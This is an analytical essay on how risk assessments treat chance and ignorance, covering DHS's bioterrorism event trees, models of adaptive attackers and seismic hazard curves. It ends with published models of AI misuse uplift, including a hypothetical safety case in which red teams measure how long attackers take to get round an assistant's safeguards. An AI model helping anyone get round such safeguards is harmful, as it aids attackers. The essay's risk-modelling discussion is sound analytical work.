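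Nuclear safety practice in the US relies more on averages. Slides from EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, advise using mean values "with confidence" when comparing a plant's risk with the official guidelines. They also advise analysts to acknowledge uncertainty, for instance by asking how close a result is to a threshold, but not to treat the guideline as a strict cutoff. This approach would at least catch Z. Catching Y would depend on whether the analysts reported the 10% chance alongside the average.

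### One decision, one probability

Many decision theorists think the average probability is enough for a single choice. In *Uncertainty about Probability*, Howard (1988) explains what it means to be unsure about a probability by asking the analyst to imagine a "definitive number" that the analyst would adopt as the event's probability on learning it. Until then, Howard argues, logical consistency requires the analyst to use the mean of the possible definitive numbers rather than the median, which some had suggested.

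The difference can be large for catastrophes. In world B, the invented case where the yearly probability of an attack has a 90% chance of being 0.1% and a 10% chance of being 9.1%, the median is 0.1% but the mean is 1%. This is a problem for the committee's plan to ask experts for single probabilities. An expert asked for a best estimate might well give the most likely value, which in world B is a tenth of the mean required for the calculation.

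The case for using the average probability comes from expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose a perfect defence costs $2 million a year and an attack would cost $100 million. At an average probability of 1%, the expected loss without the defence is $1 million, so the defence isn't worth buying. This is true both in world B and in world A, where analysts know the probability is exactly 1%.

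The two worlds differ if the government can investigate before it decides. In world B, it would buy the defence only on learning that the probability was 9.1%. Its expected cost would fall from $1 million to

0.9 × $0.1 million + 0.1 × $2 million = $0.29 million

so learning the true probability is worth $0.71 million. In world A there is nothing to learn about the probability. Howard adds that knowing whether the event will happen must be worth at least as much as knowing its definitive number. Here it would be worth $0.98 million in either world, because the government would buy the defence only in the 1% of years with an attack.

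Pollock, who had co-written the committee's appendix, applied this reasoning to risk assessment in general. In *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?*, Cox, Brown and Pollock (2008) disagreed with official guidance that tells analysts to quantify their uncertainty about probabilities. They argued that doing so often has no value for a decision, and in particular that it is not worth doing "when final actions must be taken based on information available now."

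They are right about that case, but the BTRA does not fit it very well. The government had ordered an update at least every two years, and DHS used the results to choose research. Few of the decisions were final, and some were about which information to collect next.

Howard's analysis also shows when the mean is not enough. The probability of a given number of occurrences in n similar trials depends on the first n moments of the definitive number's distribution. The first moment is the mean, and the second also reflects the variance. In the example of two steps that share an unknown p, the mean of p is 0.5 and its variance is 0.16, so the probability of two successes is 0.5² + 0.16, or 0.41. The number of repeated attacks has no upper limit, so its average depends on every moment. Howard applied this to nuclear power and found that one plant's failure could considerably raise the probability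 that analysts should assign to the failure of a similar plant, just as one attack in world B raises the estimate for the next year.

Winkler (1996), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment*, takes the decision theorists' view further. At a basic level, he writes, "uncertainty is uncertainty," and dividing it into types is questionable. He accepts that people draw the distinction because of real practical problems, such as how to structure a model, assess probabilities and decide what information to gather, but he would rather tackle these directly. His advice fits the examples so far. The model of the two steps went wrong because it left out a shared cause, and an analyst could correct that without using the words "aleatory" and "epistemic". Risk analysts have mostly kept the distinction anyway. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) say that analysts commonly measure variation with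 frequencies and lack of knowledge with subjective probabilities.

In *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, Paté-Cornell (1996) distinguishes six levels of sophistication, from identifying a hazard, through worst cases and best estimates, to a single risk curve and finally a family of risk curves. Because a full two-layer analysis can be complex and costly, she asks when it is justified. On this scale, DHS had worked at the highest level, and the committee wanted it to move down one.

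Some critics argue that one probability is not enough even for a single choice. *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2018) begins with two urns that contain only black and white balls. Exactly half the balls in one urn are black, but the bettor knows nothing about the mix in the other. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single probability can explain this preference, because black and white would both need a chance of less than half in the unknown urn. According to the survey, such examples cast doubt on the standard Bayesian account of belief and decision.

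A Bayesian can answer that the bettor should toss a fair coin to choose a colour, which gives exactly an even chance of winning from the unknown urn too. This works for the urn, but a health ministry can't choose at random which side of a bioterrorism risk it is on. It therefore remains disputed whether officials should pay extra to avoid a poorly understood risk. If paying extra is justified, they need to know how much of the 1% reflects ignorance.

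### Mean and percentile curves in earthquake studies

Earthquake engineers have had a similar dispute. A seismic hazard curve gives the yearly frequency of shaking above each level of strength at a site. Different assumptions about faults and ground motion give different curves, but the designers of a nuclear plant need a single curve. They can average the frequencies to get a mean curve, or use a percentile curve such as the median.

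The choice between mean and median curves became important when two research groups assessed seismic hazard at nuclear plant sites in the central and eastern US in the late 1980s and early 1990s. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) reports that the engineer Cornell compared the results in 1992 and found the groups' median curves for a given site broadly similar. But one group had assumed a wider range of uncertainty, and its mean curves were significantly higher.

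Suppose two teams both put the median frequency of damaging shaking at 1 in 10,000 a year and describe their uncertainty by a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. One team puts the 84th percentile at three times the median and the other puts it at ten times. The first team's mean is then about 1.8 in 10,000, while the second team's is about 14 in 10,000, which is higher than its 84th percentile of 10 in 10,000.

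After Cornell's finding, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) wrote guidance on using expert judgement, which the NRC published in 1997. The committee told analysts to separate randomness from ignorance and to show users the full range of ignorance. It also said that the median was sometimes preferred because it is stable. For example, if nine experts put a frequency at 1 in 10,000 and a tenth expert puts it at 1 in 100, the median stays at 1 in 10,000, while the mean is about 11 times as high.

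McGuire, Cornell and Toro take the opposite view in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005), arguing that if a decision-maker needs a single curve, the mean is always preferable to a percentile. They point out that the mean agrees with modern interpretations of probability and with precedents in safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. Their argument is sound if the weights given to the experts are real probabilities. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the tenth expert is right, a plant's designers should not ignore that expert. But if an analyst has weighted all ten equally only for convenience, most of the mean comes from one person's opinion and an arbitrary weight, and users ought to know this.

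*Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies panel's review of the SSHAC guidance, raises a different objection to percentile curves. It compares two models of earthquakes at a site in the eastern US. One treats earthquakes as random events spread evenly over a region. The other represents individual faults whose number, location and stress are unknown. Both give about the same mean curve, because little is known about the faults. But in the fault model, much more of the uncertainty counts as ignorance, so the percentile curves, including the median, are very different. A decision based on a percentile therefore depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of model.

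The same would be true of bioterrorism, where reclassifying attackers' skill from ignorance to chance would shorten the bars without changing the averages.

The panel did not conclude that the mean is always enough. It cited a 1995 study by Veneziano, which found that if the estimate will stay the same over the life of a project, decisions should depend only on the mean hazard. If new information might change the estimate, decisions should also account for how large the change could be. The panel's example is a plant that must be retrofitted because the estimated hazard has risen above a legal limit. Retrofitting is expensive, while a fall in the estimate brings only a modest gain.

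Suppose a government in world B is designing a building, and its rules require stronger protection wherever the yearly probability of attack exceeds 2%. The protection costs $1 million if included now or $20 million if added later. If nobody will learn more, the estimate stays at 1% and the ordinary design is cheaper. But if intelligence agencies are about to discover the true probability, there is a 10% chance that the estimate will jump to 9.1%. The expected cost of retrofitting is then $2 million, so the government should build the stronger version now. The average probability is 1% in both cases, and the government can't postpone the decision in either. This limits the argument of Cox and colleagues, because officials who act now may still have to pay for changes when they learn more.

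Analysts also need to pay some attention to ignorance to calculate the mean well. Ake, of the NRC, warns that those who fail to capture it properly may get a biased estimate of the mean hazard. The National Academies panel answered a related worry by noting that a mean requires less information than a complete distribution, and that best estimates often give a result close to the mean. That is reassuring when the range is narrow, but in the calculation with two teams, the second team's mean was 14 times its median.

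Engineers still haven't settled on one curve to account for ignorance. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas report that designers use, for example, either the mean curve or the 84th-percentile curve. They compared 30 assessments, nearly all for nuclear sites and about half done under the SSHAC guidelines. Which level of the guidelines a team followed had little effect on how much uncertainty it reported, but results were more scattered among teams that didn't follow them. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas recommend that analysts routinely calculate and report total uncertainty, but warn that analysts could anchor on typical figures from past studies.

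The panel suggested a simpler display with one mean curve for each expert. These curves do not depend on how an expert separates randomness from ignorance, and the distance between them shows how much the decision depends on which expert one believes. The panel admitted that this is only a substitute for forecasting how the estimate will change, since future evidence may prove all the experts wrong.

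DHS could have done something similar by running its event tree once with each expert's average probabilities. Officials would have seen how much the ranking depended on the choice of expert, and no default rule would have set the length of the bars. But DHS would have had to keep each expert's answers separate, and according to the National Research Council chapter, the 2006 assessment had used each group's consensus.

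## Is an attacker's choice randomness, ignorance or neither?

Attackers can see what a defender has done and switch to another pathogen or target. A storm's path, by contrast, does not depend on which town has raised its levee, and replacing a worn valve does not make the valve next to it more likely to fail. The calculations so far have nonetheless treated an attacker's choice like the weather, by assigning it a probability and multiplying by it.

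The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the committee's 2008 review, gives the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 as an example. Terrorists checked the bomb onto a flight from Malta, where the airline had minimal security. Nobody inspected the bag at Frankfurt or London, because staff at each airport assumed it had been inspected in Malta. An analyst who had studied only the flight from London would have missed the bomb's route through Malta.

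### Two routes

Suppose attackers can take one of two routes. The first succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.4, and a success on either causes a harm of 100. Experts judge that attackers will choose the first route with probability 0.7. The expected harm is then

0.7 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 47

The defender can either harden the first route, which cuts an attack's probability of success there to 0.1, or strengthen both routes, which cuts it to 0.3 on each. The table compares the two defences against attackers who choose between the routes with fixed probabilities and against attackers who always pick the better route.

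| Defence | Expected harm, choice fixed at 0.7 and 0.3 | Expected harm, attackers pick the better route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 50 |
| Harden the first route | 19 | 40 |
| Strengthen both routes | 30 | 30 |

Hardening the first route seems to prevent 28 units of harm if the attack probabilities are treated as fixed, but it prevents 10 when attackers can switch routes. The error also leads to the wrong decision, which is to harden one route when strengthening both would be better.

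Adding a layer for ignorance does not correct this. If the experts replace 0.7 with a distribution that averages 0.7, the expected harm after hardening is still 19, however wide the distribution. The family of risk curves would include the case where every attacker takes the second route, but only as an unlikely extreme. The distribution describes attackers whose preferences are unknown but do not change in response to the defence.

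An event tree can still give the right answer if its choice probabilities depend on the defence. With the first route hardened, the tree would give the second route a probability of 1 and an expected harm of 40. The mistake is to keep using the old probabilities after the defence has changed. Analysts who get these probabilities directly from experts would have to ask them again about every defence the government is considering.

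### Probabilities as outputs

The National Research Council points out that if a scientific discovery completely changed the estimated harm from a pathogen, no probability in the BTRA's event tree would change, although real terrorists and officials might both change their plans. The tree's probabilities depended on earlier steps in an attack but not on what the attackers hoped to achieve.

The committee therefore wanted the probabilities of attackers' choices to be "the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". Experts can supply these probabilities directly only if they have thought through the attackers' entire decision, including every alternative and where it might lead. The committee considered this very difficult for an attack with so many steps and saw no evidence that anyone had done it.

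In its summary, the National Research Council objects to the "exclusive use" of elicited probabilities for terrorists' decisions and recommends other models in addition to event trees. Experts would still provide information about the attackers' resources and the technical difficulty of each step.

The committee wanted to estimate the risk from hypothetical attacks designed to get around US defences, which would give a conservative figure. It did not claim that this approach would predict what terrorists do. In an appendix to the National Academies review, Gerald Brown and two colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School call the BTRA descriptive and their own model prescriptive. Someone who wants to know how many deaths to expect over the next decade needs a description of what attackers are likely to do. An official choosing between two defences may need to know only the worst outcome that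 each would allow.

### Attackers who maximize damage

The committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, proposed a Bioterrorist Decision Model that kept much of the 2006 event tree. As the National Research Council describes it, the model assumes that terrorists take the option with the greatest expected damage at each of their decisions, instead of choosing at random. Experts give single probabilities for the remaining chance events. The model also drops the stages for the frequency of attacks and for repeated attacks, and adds a simple consequence model at the end of each path.

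The computer finds the attackers' choices by working backwards from the last decision. It calculates the expected damage from each option there and keeps the largest figure, which it uses to compare the options at the decision before, and so on back to the start. US actions appear as chance events because the model is built from the point of view of the terrorists, who do not know what the defenders will do. After a change in the defences, the analyst updates the probabilities of those events and runs the model again.

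Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) extended the idea in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*. In their model, the defender invests, the attackers choose an attack, and the defender responds to it. Chance still determines whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. They demonstrated the model with invented data, so its results are not estimates of the danger from bioterrorism.

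Brown and his colleagues wrote the same sequence as an optimization problem. Let D(d, a) be the expected damage from attack a when the defender has chosen strategy d, and let M(d, a, m) be the damage that a response m then prevents. The defender looks for the strategy that achieves

min over d of max over a of [D(d, a) − max over m of M(d, a, m)]

The defender first chooses the strategy that keeps the worst-case damage as low as possible. The attackers then choose the attack that will do the most damage despite the defender's best response, and the defender makes that response. In the committee's example, the government can buy 100 million doses of one of two anthrax vaccines, but not both. Its purchase limits how it can respond to an attack, and the attackers may know which vaccine it bought.

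In the model, hiding how well the country could respond also achieves little if attackers would choose the same target either way. In the two-route example, secrecy would reduce the expected harm from 40, if the first route is hardened openly, to 10, if attackers don't know about the hardening and take that route anyway. The committee doubted that the government could hide large investments, though it might hide how well they would work.

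These models have limitations. Without a stage for the frequency of attacks, the Bioterrorist Decision Model estimates the harm from an attack but not its probability. It cannot show whether a defence would persuade a group to give up, although attackers also choose whether to attack at all. Small differences in expected harm can also decide an attacker's choice. If one option has an expected harm of 50 and another 49, every attacker in the model takes the first, even if the analysts' estimates could easily be wrong by 10.

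Another of the committee's appendixes addresses that second problem by drawing many random sets of consequences, solving the game for each set and counting how often each choice is best. Nearly equal options then get similar probabilities. These probabilities again reflect ignorance, but about the damage rather than the attackers.

The committee defended the assumption of maximum damage by citing al-Qaeda's training manual. It added that if terrorists want something else, the defender will do better than the model indicates. That is true for any given defence, since the model already assumes the attack with the most expected harm, but the assumption can still lead the defender to choose the wrong defence. If attackers would always use the first route, perhaps because its target is a famous building, hardening only that route would leave an expected harm of 10. A defender who planned for the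 worst case would strengthen both routes, leaving an expected harm of 30.

### The case for event trees

DHS called the committee's approach worst-case planning and thought it assumed knowledge that terrorists do not have. An effective biological attack involves many complex and often unintuitive steps. The US government had spent a decade developing consequence models and still could not always predict the harm. DHS did not believe that terrorists had comparable models, or that a terrorist organization's aims reduce easily to one quantity to maximize.

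A model of attackers' choices should therefore use what DHS called "perceived consequences", the harm that terrorists expect from each option. But DHS said the data for this did not exist. The department already had trouble tracking what terrorists did, let alone what they believed about pathogens.

In the two-route example, attackers might wrongly believe that the second route succeeds only 5% of the time. If the defender then cuts the first route's chance of success to 10%, these attackers still prefer it, and the expected harm is 10 instead of 40. So DHS was right that attackers who make mistakes may do much less damage than the committee's models assume. But this doesn't justify fixed probabilities, because the same attackers would switch to the second route if the defender cut the first route's chance of success to 1%.

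DHS also denied that the BTRA had ignored the fact that attackers are intelligent. Before giving their probabilities, intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' objectives and decision-making, and they had information about choices real groups had made. At a meeting in February 2007, Pollock defended this approach against Parnell and Brown, saying that an analyst could take the adversary's reasoning into account and still express the result as one probability.

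Pollock's point is correct for the defences the analyst has in mind. An expert who says 0.7 may have considered everything the attackers know, but that answer assumes nobody has hardened the first route. Closing a gap in the country's defences makes the old answer unreliable. The two-yearly updates let experts reconsider, but only after officials had spent the money.

DHS asked Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell to poll leading risk analysts and review the literature. Their May 2008 letter to the president of the National Academies is among DHS's attachments. In its main reply, DHS concluded from their work that eliciting probabilities for terrorists' decisions was reasonable at best and debatable at worst, though it acknowledged that the poll was not a full discussion of the issues. Such a poll can show that specialists disagree, which was enough to support DHS's complaint that the committee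 had treated the matter as settled, but it can't show that the probabilities in the BTRA were good.

Two years later, Ezell, Bennett (who managed the BTRA programme), von Winterfeldt and colleagues (2010) defended the approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They proposed expected harm as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, calculated by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and its consequences. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural hazards or engineered systems in this respect.

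They were right in principle, because a defender can have a probability for anything, including what an enemy will do after seeing a new fence. But this is hard in practice because the defender needs a separate probability for every fence. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism* (2011) applies event trees, decision trees, game theory and combinations of them to the same illustrative problem. It says the analyst can choose to represent terrorists' decisions either as uncertainties for the defender or as decisions by the attacker.

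### When attackers know more than the analysts

Brown, who had sat on the committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox replied to Ezell and colleagues in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), which argues that an assessment can change the probabilities it estimates. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood. If attackers learn the ranking and avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they look too hard, they will choose the third. The two attacks ranked most likely then have a probability of zero. If attackers instead try whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, any ranking will prove correct, so a random one would be as accurate as the experts'.

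Both cases require attackers to know the ranking. The BTRA's ranking was classified, but attackers do not need to read it if they can see the defences that officials built because of it.

Brown and Cox also object to the formula itself, because the probability that an attack succeeds depends on when the attackers decide to try. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Attackers who wait for a chance of at least 50% will wait two days on average and succeed 75% of the time. Those who wait for at least 90% will wait ten days on average and succeed 95% of the time. An expert who estimates a 75% success rate is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, something about how good a chance the attackers will wait for.

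In their main example, the attackers need not know anything about the assessment. Both sides believe that attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6. Either would kill a million people if nobody had prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily against one attack, reducing the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000. The attackers care only about success, so under a standard analysis they will choose B and the defender should prepare heavily for it.

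But suppose the attackers can first find out whether B would work. With probability 0.6 they learn that it would, and they carry it out. With probability 0.4 they learn that it would not, and they try A. Preparing heavily for B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while preparing lightly for both saves 576,000. Brown and Cox's inputs also give the expected deaths if the attackers can research both attacks, assuming that they choose A when both would work and do nothing when neither would:

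| What attackers can find out | Expected deaths, heavy preparation for B | Expected deaths, light preparation for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender does not know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the defence whose worst expected result is least bad. Here, that defence is light preparation for both attacks, whose worst expected result is 144,000 deaths rather than 342,000. But if the attackers can't find out anything, this choice leads to 60,000 more deaths on average.

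A defender who is willing to assign probabilities to the rows could do better. If only the first two rows are possible, heavy preparation for B is the better choice when there is more than a 37.5% chance that attackers can find out nothing. Robust optimization doesn't require this probability, which is an advantage if any estimate of it would be a guess.

The table also contradicts Brown and Cox's conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when attackers can research both attacks. They reason that the attackers will then sometimes give up, and the probability of an attempt does fall from 100% to 72%. But every attempt now succeeds, so without any preparation the expected number of deaths is 720,000, compared with 600,000 if the attackers can find out nothing.

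In a reply to the article, Ezell and Collins called it obvious that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. This is true of the result of the attackers' research, but the defender in Brown and Cox's example doesn't need that result. Knowing that attackers can test B, and that B has a 0.6 chance of passing, is enough to predict B with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. Analysts need a model of what attackers could learn and how they would respond. Brown and Cox agree that such modelling is possible and consider it essential.

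They also doubt that experts can forecast opponents' behaviour. They cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as evidence that experts' probabilities for political events are slightly less useful than random guesses. They also cite an evaluation of a US military programme for predicting international crises. The programme aimed for 80% accuracy, and very simple models came close, mostly by predicting that existing conflicts would continue, but they would have missed every new conflict. Tetlock studied political forecasts in general, so his results do not show how well intelligence analysts can judge a particular group. But the problem with measuring accuracy is especially relevant to bioterrorism, where an analyst who always predicted no attack would almost always be right.

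DHS and its critics were partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. Terrorists probably know less than the government about how a pathogen would spread through a city, but they know more about their own skills and plans and whether their last experiment worked.

### The attackers' decision from the defender's side

Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, proposed a method that can represent both kinds of gap. The method keeps the idea of the committee, on which Banks had also served, that attackers choose what suits them best, but does not assume the defender knows what that is.

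Most models of conflict between defenders and terrorists come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. Standard game theory usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and probabilities, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. A government and a secret cell clearly do not have common knowledge. Adversarial risk analysis does not assume it, and *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, a later application of the method, identifies this as the main difference from standard game theory.

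Suppose the attackers see the defence d before they choose an attack a, which then has an outcome s. If the defender could read their minds, their choice would follow from their expected utility

ψ(d, a) = Σ u(a, s) × p(s | d, a)

where u is the value they place on each outcome, p is the probability they give it, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. They would choose the attack with the highest ψ. The defender knows neither u nor p and so describes both with probability distributions. A computer draws one u and one p, finds the best attack for those attackers, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which attack a comes out best is the defender's probability that the attackers will choose a, given d. The defender does the same for every possible defence and picks the one with the lowest expected harm.

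The choice probabilities are therefore outputs, as the committee wanted, and they change with the defence. They are rarely exactly 0 or 1, because the defender is unsure about the attackers.

The two-route example is small enough to do without a computer. With no defence, all the attackers considered here prefer the first route. The defender is unsure about three things that determine whether they will switch if the first route is hardened:

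| The defender is unsure about | Attackers might switch if | Probability | Attackers stay if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their aims | they care only about success | 0.75 | they value success on the first route five times as much |
| Their beliefs | they judge both routes correctly | 0.8 | they think the second route works only 5% of the time |
| Their reasoning | they look at the defences and reconsider | 0.9 | they stick to their original plan |

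Attackers switch only if all three conditions in the second column hold. If the three are independent, the probability is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.54. The expected harm after hardening is then 0.46 × 10 + 0.54 × 40, or 26.2. Strengthening both routes still gives 30, so hardening is slightly better, but it would be worse if the probability of switching were above two-thirds.

The uncertainty in this example has three sources. Whether an attempt on a given route succeeds is a matter of chance. Uncertainty about the attackers' aims and beliefs is epistemic, meaning it comes from ignorance. The third source is uncertainty about how the opponent reasons, which Banks, Ríos and Ríos Insua call concept uncertainty in a later book on the method. This is also ignorance, but about which model of the opponent is right rather than the values within it.

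Keeping these apart shows which intelligence is worth collecting. If the defender could learn the attackers' aims, there would be a 75% chance of finding that they care only about success. The probability of switching would then be 0.72, and strengthening both routes would be better. Otherwise the attackers would stay, and hardening would reduce the harm to 10. The expected harm would be

0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 = 25

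which is 1.2 less than without the information. Learning what the attackers believe about the routes would reduce the expected harm by only 0.2. Learning how they reason would not reduce it at all, because hardening is the better choice either way. A single elicited probability of 0.54 would lead to the same defence but could not show any of this.

Whether the 0.54 represents ignorance or chance also depends on how many groups there are. If one group attacks twice, with the same aims, beliefs and reasoning each time, the probability that it takes the second route both times is 0.54. If two unrelated groups attack once each, and their aims, beliefs and reasoning vary at random, the probability that both take the second route is 0.54², or about 0.29. An analyst who has modelled the attackers' characteristics can tell the two cases apart.

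The reasoning gets harder if neither side can see the other's move. The attackers' choice then depends on what they think the defender will do, which depends on what they think the defender expects of them, and so on. Game theorists end this regress by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender can assign a probability to each of several possibilities, for example that the attackers ignore the defender, think one step ahead, or think two steps ahead. In Brown and Cox's example, the attackers who avoid the top of an experts' ranking are thinking at least one step ahead.

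DHS's complaint about missing data applies to this method too, because somebody has to supply the 0.75, the 0.8 and the 0.9. The 0.9 is probably the hardest to support with evidence. The committee recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win, as a fairly cheap way for officials to learn what they have overlooked about their opponents. These exercises can suggest ways of reasoning that the analysts had not considered, but they can't show how common each one is among real terrorists. This method's advantage over the BTRA is that experts answer questions about the attackers once, and the model then calculates the consequences for each defence.

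### Attackers who randomize on purpose

So far, an attacker's choice has been uncertain only because the defender did not know enough about the attacker. But attackers sometimes have a reason to choose at random. Suppose the defender can secretly guard one of the two routes, which cuts the probability that an attack on that route succeeds to 0.1. If the attackers always took the same route, a defender who noticed would always guard it.

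In equilibrium, the attackers take the first route with probability 3/7 and the second with probability 4/7, while the defender guards the first with probability 4/7 and the second with probability 3/7. An attempt on either route then succeeds about 27% of the time. The defender also gains from randomizing, because openly guarding the first route would send the attackers to the second, where they would succeed 40% of the time.

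The attackers' 3/7 probability counts as randomness, because even a spy who knew their aims, their beliefs and exactly how they decide could not say which route they would take tomorrow. But it depends on the defences, unlike the bias of a loaded die. If the defender improved the guard so that no attack on a guarded first route could succeed, the equilibrium probability would fall from 3/7 to 3/8. Such probabilities are also outputs of the committee's optimization model.

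Randomizing helps attackers only when the defender might otherwise predict their choice and act on it. If the defences are visible and can't change before the attack, attackers can take the best route. A group that has spent years producing one pathogen has little left to randomize except the time and place. Once the attackers have drawn lots, their route is a fact the defender doesn't know, and an informant could reveal it.

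## How do current models of AI misuse treat the two?

Like the BTRA, most published models of AI misuse combine a chain of steps, expert elicitation and Monte Carlo simulation. They estimate uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases an attacker's chance of success or the harm done. To do this, they calculate the risk at least twice, with and without AI. Several models report an interval around the result, but the intervals measure different things.

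### From attempts to harm

The most detailed models come from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. They multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. An attempt succeeds only if the attackers complete every step. Murray and colleagues do the calculation for attackers without useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with AI that can solve every task in two standard benchmarks of hacking skill.

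Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the uplift for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues gave the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles and used its answers in place of the experts'. Estimated damage rose with the AI of 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

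*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model is a chain of estimates: the number of people at each of three levels of scientific training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past the authorities, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. The values come from case studies, comparisons with other rare events, survey data and interviews.

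The main scenario assumes that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers with planning. Without new safeguards, the yearly probability of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). Six experts and five superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting, reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates, with median probabilities of 0.1% and 0.6%.

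The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* uses direct estimates instead of a chain of steps. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This event is broader than Righetti's because it is not limited to lone attackers. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

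Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could argue that its AI assistant is safe enough to release. Their example is hypothetical, so it contains no estimate for a real system. The expected yearly harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D the expected damage from a success, p(t) the probability of success after working for a time t, and f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work. Safeguards reduce the risk by making attackers spend time getting round them. The developer measures this time by paying a red team to try.

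Suppose there are five attempts a year. Half the attackers will work for six months, which gives them a 2% chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and half will work for a year, which gives them 6%. The average is 4%, or 0.2 successes a year. If getting round the safeguards takes six months, the first group has no time left and the second has six months, which gives it a 2% chance. The average falls to 1%, or 0.05 successes a year.

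### What the intervals measure

| Estimate | Interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, cyberattacks | Middle 50% | Ignorance about average yearly damage, including disagreement among experts |
| Righetti, lone attackers | 90% | Ignorance about the yearly probability; for deaths, possibly some chance as well |
| Forecasting Research Institute, epidemics | 95% | How far the median might move with a different sample of experts |
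| Clymer and colleagues, safeguards | None | The result is a single expected value |

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how SaferAI calculates its intervals. The computer draws one value for every parameter, calculates the expected damage from those values, and then starts again with a new draw. All the spread in the results therefore comes from ignorance about the parameters. Like the bars on DHS's main chart, the intervals show uncertainty about average harm. Murray and colleagues mention that a second loop inside the first could simulate chance, but they left it out to keep the method simple.

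The methodology paper gives two examples of claims that a risk model might allow, a probability that yearly cyber damage exceeds some amount and 90% confidence that *expected* yearly damage exceeds $1 billion. A single loop over parameters can support only the second. Suppose analysts know that an attack causing $110 billion in damage has a 1% chance of happening each year and that no other damage is possible. Expected yearly damage is $1.1 billion, so they can be certain that it exceeds $1 billion, but the chance that actual damage exceeds $1 billion next year is only 1%.

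The cyber paper acknowledges that officials may prefer the probability of exceeding a given level of harm, and that rare, enormous losses need a separate model. SaferAI's companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), recommends aiming for the higher levels of Paté-Cornell's scale when decisions about AI have high stakes. The top level is a family of risk curves. The cyber models fall short of it because they produce a distribution of expected damage, which doesn't contain even one risk curve.

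The width of an interval can also change the estimate of uplift itself. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage was lower with the AI of 2025 than without it. One reason was that the simulated experts thought the tools might mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also attribute the result to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often much narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline.

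For quantities such as the number of attackers, the models use a distribution with this mean:

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

Suppose that without AI the most likely number of attackers is 10, with a range from 2 to 78 and a mean of 20. With AI, the most likely number is 12, with a range from 6 to 24 and a mean of 13. The most likely number has risen, but the mean has fallen by about a third because the range is narrower. SaferAI measures uplift by comparing means, so in this example AI would seem to reduce the number of attackers.

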